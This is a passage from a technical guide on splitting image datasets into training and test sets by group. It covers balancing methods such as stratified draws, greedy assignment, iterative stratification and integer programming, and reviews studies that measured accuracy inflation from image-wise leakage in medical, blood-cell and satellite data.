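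After removing duplicates, Ahmed and Abbas had 109,107 photographs in 109,090 groups. No known group crossed the new split, but nearly every photograph was its own group, so the split was practically image-wise and could still put photographs from the same farm, camera or photographer on both sides. They then tested how well simple classifiers could predict the 120 plant-health labels from information that has little to do with disease. Technical metadata alone gave an accuracy of 20.6%, and the borders and framing of the photographs gave 23.7%, compared with 0.8% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may reflect real differences between crops, but the results suggest that photographs with the same label often share a source that the search for duplicates missed.

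## Assigning groups while keeping categories and classes balanced

Once every image belongs to a group, the developer assigns each group to training or testing. Drawing apps at random keeps each app whole, but the test set may end up with too few screens, no music apps or no sliders. If it has no sliders, a detector's recall for sliders, the share of them it finds, is 0/0 and therefore undefined. *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas, 2011) points out that if one class has no score, the average over all classes is undefined too.

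Developers try to prevent this by stratification, which means giving each set about the same proportions of given classes or categories. This is easy when they can assign images one at a time. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, divides every class almost exactly 80/10/10, with its 274 curlew chicks split into 219, 27 and 28. But that split doesn't keep all the images from a camera site in the same set. A group-wise split can rarely be so exact, because all of an app's screens and sliders have to go into the same set.

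### An example with six apps

Suppose a small collection contains these apps.

| App | Category | Screens | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finance | 40 | 4 |
| B | Finance | 20 | 0 |
| C | Music | 20 | 8 |
| D | Music | 10 | 4 |
| E | Finance | 10 | 0 |
| F | Music | 20 | 0 |

There are 120 screens and 16 sliders in total. The developer wants the test set to contain a quarter of each, or 30 screens and 4 sliders, and to include both categories. Thirty screens can only come from one app with twenty screens and one with ten, so there are six candidate pairs.

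| Test apps | Screens | Sliders | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 30 | 4 | Finance, music |
| B and E | 30 | 0 | Finance |
| C and D | 30 | 12 | Music |
| C and E | 30 | 8 | Finance, music |
| D and F | 30 | 4 | Music |
| E and F | 30 | 0 | Finance, music |

Only B with D meets all three requirements. A computer can check all 64 ways to divide six apps between two sets, but each extra app doubles the number of ways. For 4,068 apps, that number has more than 1,200 digits.

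### The general problem

Let group g have n_g images, of which the whole collection has N, and m_gc objects of class c, of which it has M_c. Let s_p be the share of the data that set p should receive, and let x_gp equal 1 if group g goes to set p and 0 otherwise. Each group goes to exactly one set, so Σ_p x_gp = 1 for every g. Within that constraint, the developer wants

Σ_g n_g·x_gp ≈ s_p·N for every set p,

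Σ_g m_gc·x_gp ≈ s_p·M_c for every set p and class c,

and the same for the number of images in each source category, such as finance or music.

Image counts are usually enough to balance a split for whole-image classification, because each image has one label. They can be a poor guide for object detection, where a detector's score for a class depends on how many objects of that class are in the test set. *Smelly, dense, and spreaded* (2025) introduces a collection of artworks with boxes around objects that suggest a smell. Its 90:10 split puts 9.5% of the images (448 of 4,712) but 15.4% of the boxes (5,865 of 38,116) in the test set. Test images have about thirteen boxes on average, and training images have fewer than eight.

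Matching the total number of objects doesn't guarantee enough examples of rare classes either. In *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a collection of street obstacles seen from a pedestrian's height, the test set has 6.7% of the images and 5.9% of the objects, but only 19 traffic barrels. The validation set has 17. A developer should therefore count both the objects in each class and the groups that contain that class. C's eight sliders probably share a design, so they represent sliders in general less well than eight sliders from eight apps would.

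Exact balance is hard to find because the task includes the partition problem, which is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two lists with the same total. Giving each set exactly half the screens means solving this problem for the groups' screen counts. The problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

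Balancing screen counts alone is usually easy. A program can build a table of every screen total that some combination of apps reaches. For Apple's 4,068 apps and 77,637 screens, this takes about 316 million simple steps, or a matter of seconds. But the table needs another dimension for each class and category that must also be balanced, and with a dozen of them it becomes far too large.

Sometimes no acceptable split exists. A class has to occur in at least two groups to be in both the training and test sets, and in at least three if there is also a validation set. If C had all the sliders, they would all be in training or all in testing. The developer would then have to collect more apps with sliders or admit that the data can't be used to measure how well the detector finds sliders in new apps.

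Balance is also difficult when there are few groups. In *SortWaste*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) filmed rubbish on the conveyor belt of a sorting plant and labelled eight materials. They cut the film into scenes of 200 consecutive frames, dropped the first five frames of each, and assigned whole scenes to the training, validation and test sets, aiming for a 70/15/15 split. The image counts imply 27 scenes, divided 19/4/4. The test set has 14.8% of the images but only 9.6% of the cardboard, and the validation set has 19.7% of the cardboard. Inácio and colleagues say they could not meet the targets exactly because some materials are more frequent in some scenes than in others. But there are only about 155 million ways to choose four of the 27 scenes for validation and four for testing, so a computer could have checked them all and found the best one.

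### Redrawing until the sets match

Zhang and colleagues split Apple's app screens by dividing the apps at random and drawing again if the two sets differed too much in app categories, number of screens per app or proportions of each type of control. After several draws, they had 72,635 training screens and 5,002 test screens.

The test set has 6.4% of the screens and 110 of the 1,808 sliders, the rarest type, which is close to the proportional share of about 116. The main score, a mean average precision of 71.3%, gives each of thirteen classes the same weight, so the 110 sliders count for as much as the test set's 47,045 pieces of text.

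Redrawing takes a few lines of code and can handle any requirement a program can check. In the six-app example, drawing two apps at random gives B and D once in 15 attempts on average. Drawing one finance app and one music app raises the chance to one in nine. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) uses this kind of stratified draw for video of crowds. It sorts whole scenes by difficulty and lighting, then divides the scenes of each kind at random in a fixed ratio, so the hard scenes don't all end up in training.

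The number of draws needed can rise steeply with the number of requirements. If ten independent requirements are each met in half the draws, only one draw in 1,024 meets all ten, on average. Thousands of draws take little computing time, since each needs only some counting, but with dozens of rare classes even millions of draws may not produce a balanced split. The developer then can't tell whether such a split is rare or doesn't exist.

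A developer may use class counts to choose between splits, but must never use the model's scores. Suppose scores across splits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of 20 splits will then score about 5.6 points above the average because its test set has easier apps, although the model is no better. Class counts don't show which apps are easy for the detector, so choosing by them doesn't favour a high score. The developer should set the tolerances in advance and accept the first split that meets them. Training a detector on each of several acceptable splits and keeping the best result would also be choosing by score.

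### Greedy assignment in scikit-learn

A greedy method takes the groups one at a time, puts each where it fits best at that moment, and never moves it again. scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* does this for cross-validation. According to its documentation, each group appears in exactly one test fold, and the folds preserve class proportions as far as possible without splitting groups.

The code, available in Debian's *_split.py*, first counts the images of each class in each group. It then sorts the groups by how much these counts differ from one another, measured by their standard deviation, with the largest first. For each group it tries every fold in turn. If y_jc is the number of images of class c that fold j would then have, and Y_c is the number in the whole collection, it calculates

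E = average over classes c of [standard deviation over folds j of (y_jc / Y_c)]

and puts the group in the fold with the lowest E. If several folds tie, it prefers the one with the fewest images.

The method accepts only one label per image, so it can't represent a screen with text, two toggles and a slider. If we assume that every slider in the example is on a separate screen, we can label each screen "slider" or "no slider" and run the method. With four folds, each should have 30 screens and 4 sliders.

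The program takes the apps in the order A, B, F, E, C, D. The first four each get their own fold, since that spreads the screens without sliders most evenly. C joins E, giving a fold with 30 screens and 8 sliders. D can then join either B or F, which the program scores equally because the labels don't include categories. Joining B forms the test set that the developer wanted, while joining F forms a fold with only music apps. The developer could add the category to the label, as in "finance, slider", but this would create more and smaller classes.

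C comes late in the order although it has half of all the sliders. It has 12 screens without a slider and 8 with one, and the standard deviation of these counts is small because they are nearly equal. Large apps in which one class dominates tend to come first, but they aren't always the hardest to place.

The software can also fail to warn about the most serious problem. It warns if a class has fewer images than there are folds, but it doesn't count groups. A class with a hundred images, all from one app, triggers no warning in five-fold cross-validation, even though four of the five test folds will have none of them.

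A simpler tool, GroupKFold, ignores classes. With shuffling off, it takes the largest groups first and adds each to the fold with the fewest images, but with shuffling on, it gives the folds equal numbers of groups, whatever their size. Its documentation incorrectly states that the folds have about the same number of images with shuffling on. Anyone who uses either tool should print the counts for every fold before training.

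### The camera-trap rule

Fergus used a different greedy rule for the British camera-trap archive, after linking the images into 27,357 groups. He aimed to put 80% of the images in training and 10% each in validation and testing. He began with the species that had the fewest images, so that common species wouldn't fill the held-out sets first. Within each species, he took the groups from smallest to largest and placed them in validation and then in testing until each had 10% of that species. The remaining groups went to training. He also capped the overall sizes of the validation and test sets at 15% above their targets.

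Applied to the six apps, this method treats sliders, music screens and finance screens as three species and aims to give the test set a quarter of each, or 4 sliders, 12.5 music screens and 17.5 finance screens.

Sliders are the rarest, and D is the smallest app that has any. Placing D in the test set supplies all 4 sliders and 10 music screens. The music quota is still 2.5 screens short, so the rule adds another music app. C and F are the same size, so suppose it picks F. For finance, it adds E and then B. Without a cap, the test set now contains B, D, E and F. Their 60 screens are half the collection and twice the target. The sliders match their quota exactly, but because apps can't be split, there are 30 music screens instead of 12.5 and 30 finance screens instead of 17.5.

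The cap limits the test set to 34.5 screens. D and F together have 30, so adding either E or B would exceed the cap, and the test set has no finance apps. If the rule is applied to finance before music, it selects D and E, and no other app fits, which leaves a test set of 20 screens. Neither order produces B and D, because the rule always selects E before the larger B.

After the greedy pass, a program can repair the split by trying exchanges of one test app for one training app and keeping any that improve the balance. Exchanging F for B in the all-music test set, or E for B in the test set that is too small, gives the desired result. This method can also get stuck when two apps would have to move at once, but it takes little computation.

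The rule worked much better on Fergus's own archive because most groups there are single images, and thousands of single images can fill almost any shortfall in a set. After he removed people, vehicles and calibration poles, the sets had 79.8%, 10.1% and 10.1% of the images.

However, taking small groups first fills the held-out sets with the smallest groups and leaves the largest for training. The archive has more than enough single images to fill both held-out sets, so long bursts, perhaps of animals that linger near the camera, mostly go to training. For apps, the test set would get those with the fewest screens, which may be simpler than the rest. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by also matching the number of screens per app.

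### Iterative stratification for images with several labels

A screen usually contains several kinds of control. Stratifying by the exact combination of controls, such as "text, toggle and slider but no checkbox", fails when most combinations are rare. Sechidis and colleagues describe a collection of 8,000 photographs in which 7,366 different combinations of 93 possible labels occur. Most of these combinations appear in only one photograph, so they can't be spread across ten folds.

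Their method, iterative stratification, balances each label separately. It first calculates how many images each set should have in total and for each label. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the label with the fewest unassigned images.
2. Take each image with that label and put it in the set that is furthest below its target for the label. If sets tie, choose the one that is furthest below its target for images overall, and if they still tie, choose at random.
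3. Reduce the chosen set's shortfall for every label on the image, and its overall shortfall, by one.

Rare labels come first because a poor distribution of them can't be fixed later, whereas plenty of images with common labels will remain to balance those labels.

Sechidis and colleagues compared their method, iterative stratification, with random assignment and with stratification by exact combination on 13 datasets. On the photographs just mentioned, with ten folds, both alternatives left 4 of the 930 pairings of fold and label without a positive image, while iterative stratification left none. On another collection, of 5,000 images with 374 labels, it reduced the number of empty pairings from 1,140 to 788 out of 3,740. Some empty pairings were unavoidable because some labels occur only once in the collection. Stratifying by exact combination preserved label proportions better on three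 datasets with few combinations. Iterative stratification also made fold sizes less even. In the collection of 8,000 photographs, the folds were on average 4.5 images away from their target of 800.

The original method assigns single images but is easy to adapt to groups. Each step assigns a whole app to one set and subtracts all its screens and objects from that set's shortfalls. In the six-app example, the training set starts 90 screens and 12 sliders short, and the test set starts 30 screens and 4 sliders short. Assigning the apps with the most sliders first, and larger apps first in a tie, gives this sequence.

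| App | Training shortfall | Test shortfall | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 sliders | 4 sliders | Training |
| A | 4 sliders, 70 screens | 4 sliders, 30 screens | Training |
| D | 0 sliders | 4 sliders | Test |
| F | 17.5 music screens | 2.5 music screens | Training |
| B | 12.5 finance screens | 17.5 finance screens | Test |
| E | 12.5 finance screens | None (2.5 over target) | Training |

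The test set is B and D, as desired, but this result depends on the order in which the program assigns the apps. If it takes the smallest app with sliders first, D and C both go to training, and the test set's sliders have to come from A. A has 40 screens, and F must be added for its music screens, so the test set has 60 screens. Placing large groups first is usually safer, because the small ones can still fill the remaining gaps.

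The Python package *iterative-stratification* implements the original method for use with scikit-learn. A developer could give it one row per app instead of one per screen, listing the types of control in each app. This keeps each app's screens together, but an app with eight sliders counts the same as an app with one, and an app with 40 screens counts the same as an app with ten. *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (2017) extends the procedure from single labels to sets of labels, which helps when a combination matters, such as a slider on the same screen as a toggle.

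### Integer programming

The formulas for the general problem are already close to an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. The developer adds a quantity to minimize, such as the total deviation from all the targets, and passes everything to a solver. The solver eliminates many assignments at once by proving that none of them can beat the best one found so far. If it finishes, it returns either the best possible split under the stated rules or a proof that no split satisfies them. For the six apps, it would find B and D. If C had all the sliders and the developer required some in both sets, the solver would prove that no such split exists, whereas redrawing would keep failing.

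DataSAIL, the software by Joeres and colleagues that splits mostly molecular data by similarity, works this way. It minimizes the total similarity between items in different sets,

L(π) = Σ sim(x, x′)·κ(x)·κ(x′),

where π is the assignment, the sum covers all pairs of clusters x and x′ in different sets, and κ is the number of items in a cluster. Two constraints preserve the balance. Set i must receive at least (1 − ε)·s_i·n of the n items, and at least (1 − δ)·s_i·n_c of the n_c items in each class c, where the developer chooses the tolerances ε and δ.

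These constraints only set minimums, but a minimum for one set also limits the size of the others. In the six-app example with ε = 0.1, the test set needs at least 27 screens and the training set at least 81, so the test set can have at most 39. A tolerance of 10% therefore allows the test set to be 10% too small or 30% too large. A developer who wants tighter limits has to add a maximum.

Joeres and colleagues proved that their problem is NP-hard, even with only two sets and one class. Their program therefore groups the items into a limited number of clusters and solves the problem for the clusters. In a test on a set of chemical compounds, about 50 clusters were enough to give good splits, and using more than 150 brought no further improvement. *De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, a review of methods in chemistry, reports that LoHi, an earlier tool that optimizes over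 individual molecules, becomes impractical above 50,000 molecules. Clustering first avoids this limit, but the best split of the clusters may not be the best split of the data.

A developer who already knows which app each image came from can solve a smaller optimization problem. Minimizing similarity between sets requires a variable for every pair of items, or about 8.3 million for 4,068 apps. Balancing counts requires only one variable for each combination of app and set, or 12,204 for three sets. The solver may still be slow, but the developer can stop it early and use the best split found so far.

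Joeres and colleagues warn that minimizing similarity between sets without the class constraint can make the balance worse when similar items tend to have the same label. For example, if music apps resemble one another and have most of the sliders, the split with the least similarity between sets puts all the music apps on one side, along with most of the sliders.

A split made by specialists is sometimes better than an automatic one. In an *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) compared DataSAIL's splits with those supplied by the creators of well-known datasets. DataSAIL's splits had lower values of a rescaled L on all 14 collections from one chemistry benchmark and on three other datasets. On PINDER, a collection of interacting proteins, the creators' split had the lower value, 0.0068 against 0.0140 for DataSAIL. The comparison favours DataSAIL because it uses the quantity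 that the software minimizes, while some of the creators had tried to limit the similarity of the closest pairs instead.

| Method | Cost | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing | Low per draw, but many draws if there are many requirements | An accepted split meets the stated tolerances | No split turns up, and the developer can't tell why |
| StratifiedGroupKFold | One pass through the groups | Groups stay whole | Poor balance with large groups, one label per image |
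| Camera-trap rule | One pass through the groups | Groups stay whole, and the held-out sets stay under the cap | The cap shuts out a class or category, small groups dominate the test set |
| Iterative stratification with groups | One pass through the groups | Groups stay whole | A large group overshoots several targets at once |
| Integer programming | Unpredictable, from seconds to days | The best split or a proof that none exists, if the solver finishes | The solver runs out of time |

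For a collection with thousands of small groups, redrawing or a greedy pass is usually good enough. With a few dozen groups, an exhaustive search or an integer program is worth the effort, because the best split may be much better than a typical one.

Small deviations in class proportions do little harm. If sliders make up 12% of the test objects instead of 13%, the developer can still calculate a score for sliders and can reweight the class scores to match the true proportions. Reweighting can't make up for a class that is missing from the test set. According to scikit-learn's documentation, stratifying by class "solves an engineering problem rather than a statistical one", and making sure that every class has a score is an engineering problem.

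### The order of work

The developer should form the groups first, then split them, and only then augment the training set or resample it by repeating images of rare classes. If the developer copies D's slider screens five times before an image-wise split, copies of the same screen land in both the training and test sets. A group-wise split keeps the copies together, but they distort the counts the split is supposed to balance, and the test set may contain artificial images.

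Zhang and colleagues augmented rare types of control during training and gave errors on them more weight. Fergus used a sampler that shows the network rare species more often. Neither needed to change the test set. Repeating sliders in the test set would add no new designs and would make sliders look more common than they are. The averages used to rescale images should also come from the training images alone. bioLeak, a package for biomedical data, refits such steps on the training part of each fold.

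The validation set should also consist of whole groups. Lavertu and colleagues apply the same splitting procedure twice, first to separate the test set and then to take a validation set from the rest. Ahmed and Abbas divided their training and validation photographs into five folds, keeping each group of duplicates in one fold.

Splitting off the test set first can rule out a suitable validation set, even when the test set is perfect. With B and D held out for testing, A and C have all the remaining sliders. A validation set of 30 screens with 4 sliders is then impossible, because A has too many screens and C has too many sliders. The developer could accept A as the validation set, with 40 screens and no music apps, or use A, C, E and F each in turn for validation. It is better to choose all three sets together, which reveals the problem before the test set is fixed.

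Once the split is final, the developer should save a list of each file's set and group identifier. Saving only the program and its random seed is risky, because a new software version may produce a different split from the same seed. Ahmed and Abbas have their list but not the full code that produced it, so they can reuse the split but can't promise to regenerate it. When they later rejected 43 photographs, they deleted them and left the others in their existing sets. Reassigning the remaining photographs would have moved some from the training set to the test set, so any earlier model would have been tested on photographs it was trained on.

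New images should join the set that their group is already in. In Fergus's last update, 26,864 groups kept their set, and only 493 new groups went through the greedy rule. A new image can also show that a training group and a test group are the same group, for example when a missing frame links two halves of a burst. Fergus's rule moves the merged group to training, although no such case occurred. This makes the test set slightly smaller, but no earlier model has trained on the images that remain in it. Moving the merged group to the test set would mean testing earlier models on images they had trained on.

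### One test set or many

With a single hold-out, the developer trains one model and tests it on one set of groups. Group k-fold cross-validation works like ordinary k-fold cross-validation but keeps all images from a group in the same fold. In leave-one-group-out cross-validation, the developer trains a separate model for each group, using all the other groups, and tests it on the group left out.

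| | Single hold-out | Group k-fold | Leave-one-group-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to train | 1 | k | One per group |
| Groups tested | A selected part | All | All |
| What has to balance | One test set | All k folds | Nothing, since each test set is one group |
| Best suited to | Large collections and lasting benchmarks | Collections with dozens or hundreds of groups | Collections with very few groups |

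Training Apple's detector took 20 hours on four graphics processors. Five-fold cross-validation would take 100 hours, and leaving out one app at a time would take more than nine years. A single hold-out was the sensible choice, and with thousands of apps, the test set could still be highly varied.

In the six-app example, a single hold-out tests only on B and D, and D supplies all four sliders in the test set, so the score for sliders depends on one app's design. Four-fold cross-validation tests on all 16 sliders, but its folds can't be balanced, because C alone has eight sliders and each fold should have four. Leaving out one app at a time gives three test sets with no sliders (B, E and F).

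Developers can work around these gaps by pooling results across folds before calculating a score. For recall, they add up the sliders that the models found in all the folds and divide by 16, instead of averaging over folds where recall may be undefined. Average precision is harder to pool because it depends on ranking detections by confidence, and a confidence of 0.8 may mean different things in models trained on different apps.

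Cross-validation also leaves no unused apps for a final test if the developer uses its results to choose settings. If there are enough groups, the developer can first hold out a balanced test set, then choose settings using group folds on the rest.

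## Measured inflation when the same images are split two ways

Grouping images and balancing the groups takes more work than splitting them randomly. To measure how much error a random split introduces, researchers can split the same images both ways and compare the scores. Several teams have done this with medical scans, blood cells and satellite patches, and found differences of 1 to 55 percentage points.

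### The clean comparison

In a clean comparison, only the assignment of images to sets changes. Both splits use the same images, labels, model and training settings, the same number of training images, and the same class proportions in each test set. Every image should also be used for testing under both splits, which cross-validation ensures. Otherwise, one split may get easier test images. For example, *More slices, less truth* (Glavaški and Velicki, 2022) reports an error of 2% for randomly split heart scans and 47% for new patients, but the second test set had only one patient per disease. Researchers then have to repeat the whole comparison with many random splits, because a good result from any one split may be due to chance.

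For a claim about new sources, the difference between the two scores estimates the inflation, L·(K − N), but it also includes the effect of training on fewer sources.

Li and Oluwadare came close to this design with the 3,064 brain-tumour slices. They started from five folds that kept each patient's slices together, and for each one they made an image-wise fold with the same number of slices of each tumour type. They trained four pretrained networks on both sets of folds, always for ten passes through the training data, so no test result influenced when training stopped. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for the three tumour types.

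All four networks scored higher on the image-wise split than on the patient-wise split, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. ResNet50, for example, scored 98.2% image-wise and 93.9% patient-wise. It misclassified 45 slices in the image-wise test and 164 in the patient-wise test, so the image-wise test missed nearly three quarters of the mistakes that the network makes on new patients. Li and Oluwadare repeated the comparison for two of the networks with three new pairs of splits and two new random starts for training, and the difference was between 3.1 and 4.7 points every time.

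They also tested whether sibling slices, meaning other slices from the test patients, caused the inflation. They kept the test slices fixed and changed part of the training set, adding either sibling slices or equally many slices of the same tumour types from other patients. When the training set included siblings from every eligible test patient, ResNet50's balanced accuracy was 5.9 points higher in one fold and 0.2 points higher in another. DenseNet121 gained 4.5 and 1.9 points. Only the 5.9-point gain remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Siblings probably help, but two folds are too few to say how much.

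*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* used a similar exchange with the smallest possible groups, the two eyes of one patient. The researchers replaced 362 left eyes in the training set with the left eyes of 362 test patients, keeping the set at 4,664 eyes. On those patients' right eyes, the AUC averaged over eight diagnostic classes was 1.2 points higher than that of a model trained without any test patients (1.0, 1.3 and 1.4 points in the three repetitions). On patients with neither eye in training, the leaky model was on average 0.4 points worse, so its advantage seems to come from the partner eye. All three repetitions were compared with the same model trained without test patients, so they are weaker evidence than three independent comparisons would be. The researchers tested only one repetition for significance, and its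 difference was not significant.

### Retinal and breast scans

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to scan a small piece of tissue in depth, producing a stack of cross-sections. In one collection of breast scans, the cross-sections are only about 18 micrometres apart, so neighbouring images show almost the same structures with similar noise.

Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, compared the two ways of splitting on three public OCT collections. The breast collection has 18,480 images of 22 people with cancer and 23 without. Srinivasan's collection has 3,231 retinal images from 15 people with age-related macular degeneration, 15 with retinal swelling caused by diabetes, and 15 who are healthy. Kermany's collection also shows retinas and is far larger.

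They trained LightOCT, a small network with two layers of image filters, from scratch with the same settings throughout. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times for each dataset and splitting method, producing 50 models per combination. It is unclear from the paper whether each repetition drew new test subjects, so the spread of the 50 scores may partly reflect differences in training rather than the choice of subjects.

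On Srinivasan's collection, average accuracy was 0.899 with a split by image and 0.603 with a split by subject. Guessing among three classes would give 0.333, so splitting by subject removed more than half of the apparent improvement over guessing. On the breast collection, the corresponding scores were 0.978 and 0.935.

Tampu and colleagues suggest that the breast collection shows a smaller difference because the task is easier. A network that is right on 93.5% of images from new people can gain at most 6.5 points from a leak. The two collections are much more alike when compared by relative change in error rate. Splitting by image lowered the measured error rate by about two thirds on the breast scans and three quarters on Srinivasan's.

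### A benchmark that came with a leak

Kermany's collection had more than 14,500 downloads by early 2022. Version 2 came already divided into 83,484 training images, 32 validation images and 968 test images, and many researchers used this division unchanged.

Each file name contains a disease, a subject number and an image number. Tampu and colleagues compared the subject numbers and found that 92% of the test images came from people who were also in the training set. For instance, image 1 of subject 8086850 was in the test set and image 6 was in the training set, and the two looked much alike. In version 3, which has 108,312 training images and 1,000 test images, they found no subject number that appeared in both sets.

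They trained LightOCT on the published division of each version and on their own two splits. These are the accuracies.

| Version | Published division | Split by image | Split by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.911 | 0.770 | 0.669 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.738 | 0.671 |

The last two columns give a fairer measure of the leak's effect than the first. They differ by 10.1 points for version 2 and 6.7 for version 3. The 21-point difference in the first column is between two published test sets that contain different images, so the leak may not explain all of it.

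Test scores were also far higher with the published division of version 2 than with a random split of the same images, although a random split also puts images from the same person in both the training and test sets. Tampu and colleagues attribute this to the published division having some of the same images, as well as the same people, in both sets. Easier test images could also explain the difference.

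It is harder to say how much the leak inflated other researchers' results. Studies that used the published split of version 3 report accuracies of 96 to 99%, about the same as studies that used version 2. The LightOCT paper reported about 96% on version 3, while Tampu and colleagues got 70% with the same network design. They had not tuned the training for each dataset, but they do not fully explain the gap. If a well-trained network correctly classifies about 97% of new patients' images, a leak can add no more than three points to its score.

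Two studies trained models on version 2 and tested them on version 3, reporting accuracies of 99.6% and 99.8%. If version 3's test subjects were among version 2's training subjects, combining the versions would have restored the overlap that version 3's new division removed.

### Brain scans with the true diagnoses

Yagis and colleagues, whose networks scored about 95% on meaningless labels, also compared the two splits using real labels. They used the same three networks and again took eight slices per person. OASIS and ADNI are public collections of scans for Alzheimer's research, PPMI is one for Parkinson's research, and Versilia is a small collection of Parkinson's scans from an Italian hospital. Half the people in each sample were healthy. The table gives the range of test accuracies across the three networks.

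| Sample | People | Split by slice | Split by person | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 94.2–99.0% | 66.0–68.9% | 28–31 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 95.2–96.9% | 66.5–70.1% | 25–29 |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 94.0–96.1% | 46.9–48.2% | 46–48 |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 92.6–97.8% | 43.0–53.9% | 41–55 |

The paper's abstract gives the inflation as 30, 29, 48 and 55 points, figures close to the largest difference in each sample rather than the average. Two of the differences in its results, both for ResNet-18, are off by 2 and 4 points when recalculated from the accuracies beside them.

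The most striking results were for Parkinson's disease. All the patients were at an early stage, and the networks did no better than chance on new people, yet splitting by slice gave accuracies of 93 to 98%. This resembles the experiment with meaningless labels, except that the labels here were real diagnoses, and a researcher who split only by slice would have appeared to have an excellent detector.

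Yagis and colleagues then repeated the comparison on ten random samples of 34 people from the 200 in OASIS. Accuracy on new people fell to between 54% and 57%, since the networks had less to learn from. With the split by slice, accuracy was about 99%, as high as or higher than with all 200, presumably because 34 people are easier to tell apart. The difference grew to between 41 and 45 points. A small study with an image-wise split can therefore appear more accurate than a large one.

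One of these comparisons used the same 200 people from OASIS as a published study by Hon and Khan, who had reported an accuracy of up to 96.25%. Their code showed that they had split by slice. With a similar network, Yagis and colleagues got about 97% when they split by slice and 66% when they split by person.

Yagis and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each split, so the way the images were split may not explain the whole difference in scores. When split by person, the networks also fitted their training data far better than the test data, and Yagis and colleagues concede that more effort to reduce this overfitting might have raised the lower scores. However, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found a similar result with a larger sample and its own methods. In that study of 666 people from ADNI, balanced accuracy was 79% with a split by person and up to 100% with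 a split by slice.

### Published Alzheimer's studies

If image-wise splits inflate scores this much, published studies that used them should report higher accuracies than those that didn't. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and sorted them by risk of leakage.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Mean accuracy | Range |
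|---|---|---|---|
| Low, with a confirmed split by person | 27 | 78.5% | 66–90% |
| Moderate, with an unclear description | 11 | 91.3% | 85–96% |
| High, for example with a split by slice | 6 | 97.1% | 95–99% |

One would expect this pattern from leakage, but the studies being compared used different people and different kinds of data, including scans, brain waves and speech. Some of the high-risk studies also had other faults, such as having no held-out set. The review mentions a direct comparison in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66%, but this is one of the OASIS results from Yagis and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence.

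Young and colleagues also checked whether each study split by person, tested its model on an independent collection, and controlled for confounders such as age, sex and scanner. Only 2 of the 44 did all three. Splitting by person was by far the most common precaution, while seven studies used an independent collection and eight fully controlled for confounders. The share of high-risk studies fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the 67% was two out of three studies.

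### Blood cells, brain waves and satellite patches

Some comparisons show only modest inflation. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used 10,661 microscope images of single blood cells from 73 people, about 146 per person, to distinguish leukaemia cells from normal ones. A pretrained network, which Albzour did not train further, converted each image into 1,280 numbers, and two standard classifiers learnt from those. The first classifier had an AUC (also written AUROC) of 0.920 with random folds and 0.880 when each person's cells were kept in the same fold. The second had 0.916 and 0.878.

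Albzour calls this a conservative estimate because a network trained on the cells themselves could also memorise how each person's cells look. The study didn't test this, but the brain scans offer some support. Yagis and colleagues trained two versions of VGG16, and the one with frozen image filters had the smaller difference in all four samples and in the small OASIS samples. The reduction was usually less than four points, though, and the frozen version still showed inflation of 25 to 46 points. Freezing the filters evidently doesn't prevent a network from exploiting related images.

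Albzour reports a single run of each comparison, so we can't tell how much the 0.04 would vary with other folds. Kashyap and Wasu's work on satellite images shows why that matters. Each of their 2,048 patches pairs two images of the same ground taken on different dates, and a classifier decides whether more than 2% of the pixels have changed. Like Albzour, Kashyap and Wasu used features from a pretrained network without retraining it.

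They first compared the splits using five random seeds, each giving a different split. The image-wise AUC minus the scene-wise AUC was 0.005, 0.075, 0.023, 0.022 and −0.042. With only one seed, they could have reported a serious leak (the second seed) or concluded that grouping by scene raises the score (the fifth).

Kashyap and Wasu therefore extended the comparison to 30 seeds. The average AUC was 0.913 image-wise and 0.903 scene-wise, and the image-wise split scored higher in 20 of the 30. The mean difference was 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.022. They give no significance test, because all 30 splits reuse the same patches and so aren't independent. The share of changed patches also varied between the scene-wise test sets, while the image-wise split kept it constant. The image-wise split most likely inflated the AUC slightly, but these data are also compatible with no inflation.

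Inflation from random splitting can vary widely between datasets, even with the same method. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* converted five-second segments of brain-wave recordings into images and trained the same pretrained network on three collections. Splitting at random instead of by person raised measured accuracy by 28.3 points in one collection, 12.8 in another and 4.0 in the third, where the difference may have been due to chance.

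### What the larger differences have in common

The next table puts the results together. For the brain scans it uses the VGG16 network with every layer retrained, for the tumour slices ResNet50, and for the blood cells the first of the two classifiers. Differences come from unrounded scores where these are available. The last column gives the share of errors that the image-wise split hid,

(image-wise score − group-wise score) / (1 − group-wise score).

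For AUC, an error is a pair of images that the model ranks in the wrong order.

| Dataset | Source groups | Metric | Image-wise | Group-wise | Difference | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | Accuracy | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.548 | 96% |
| Brain scans, Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.469 | 0.474 | 89% |
| Brain scans, Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | Accuracy | 0.970 | 0.661 | 0.309 | 91% |
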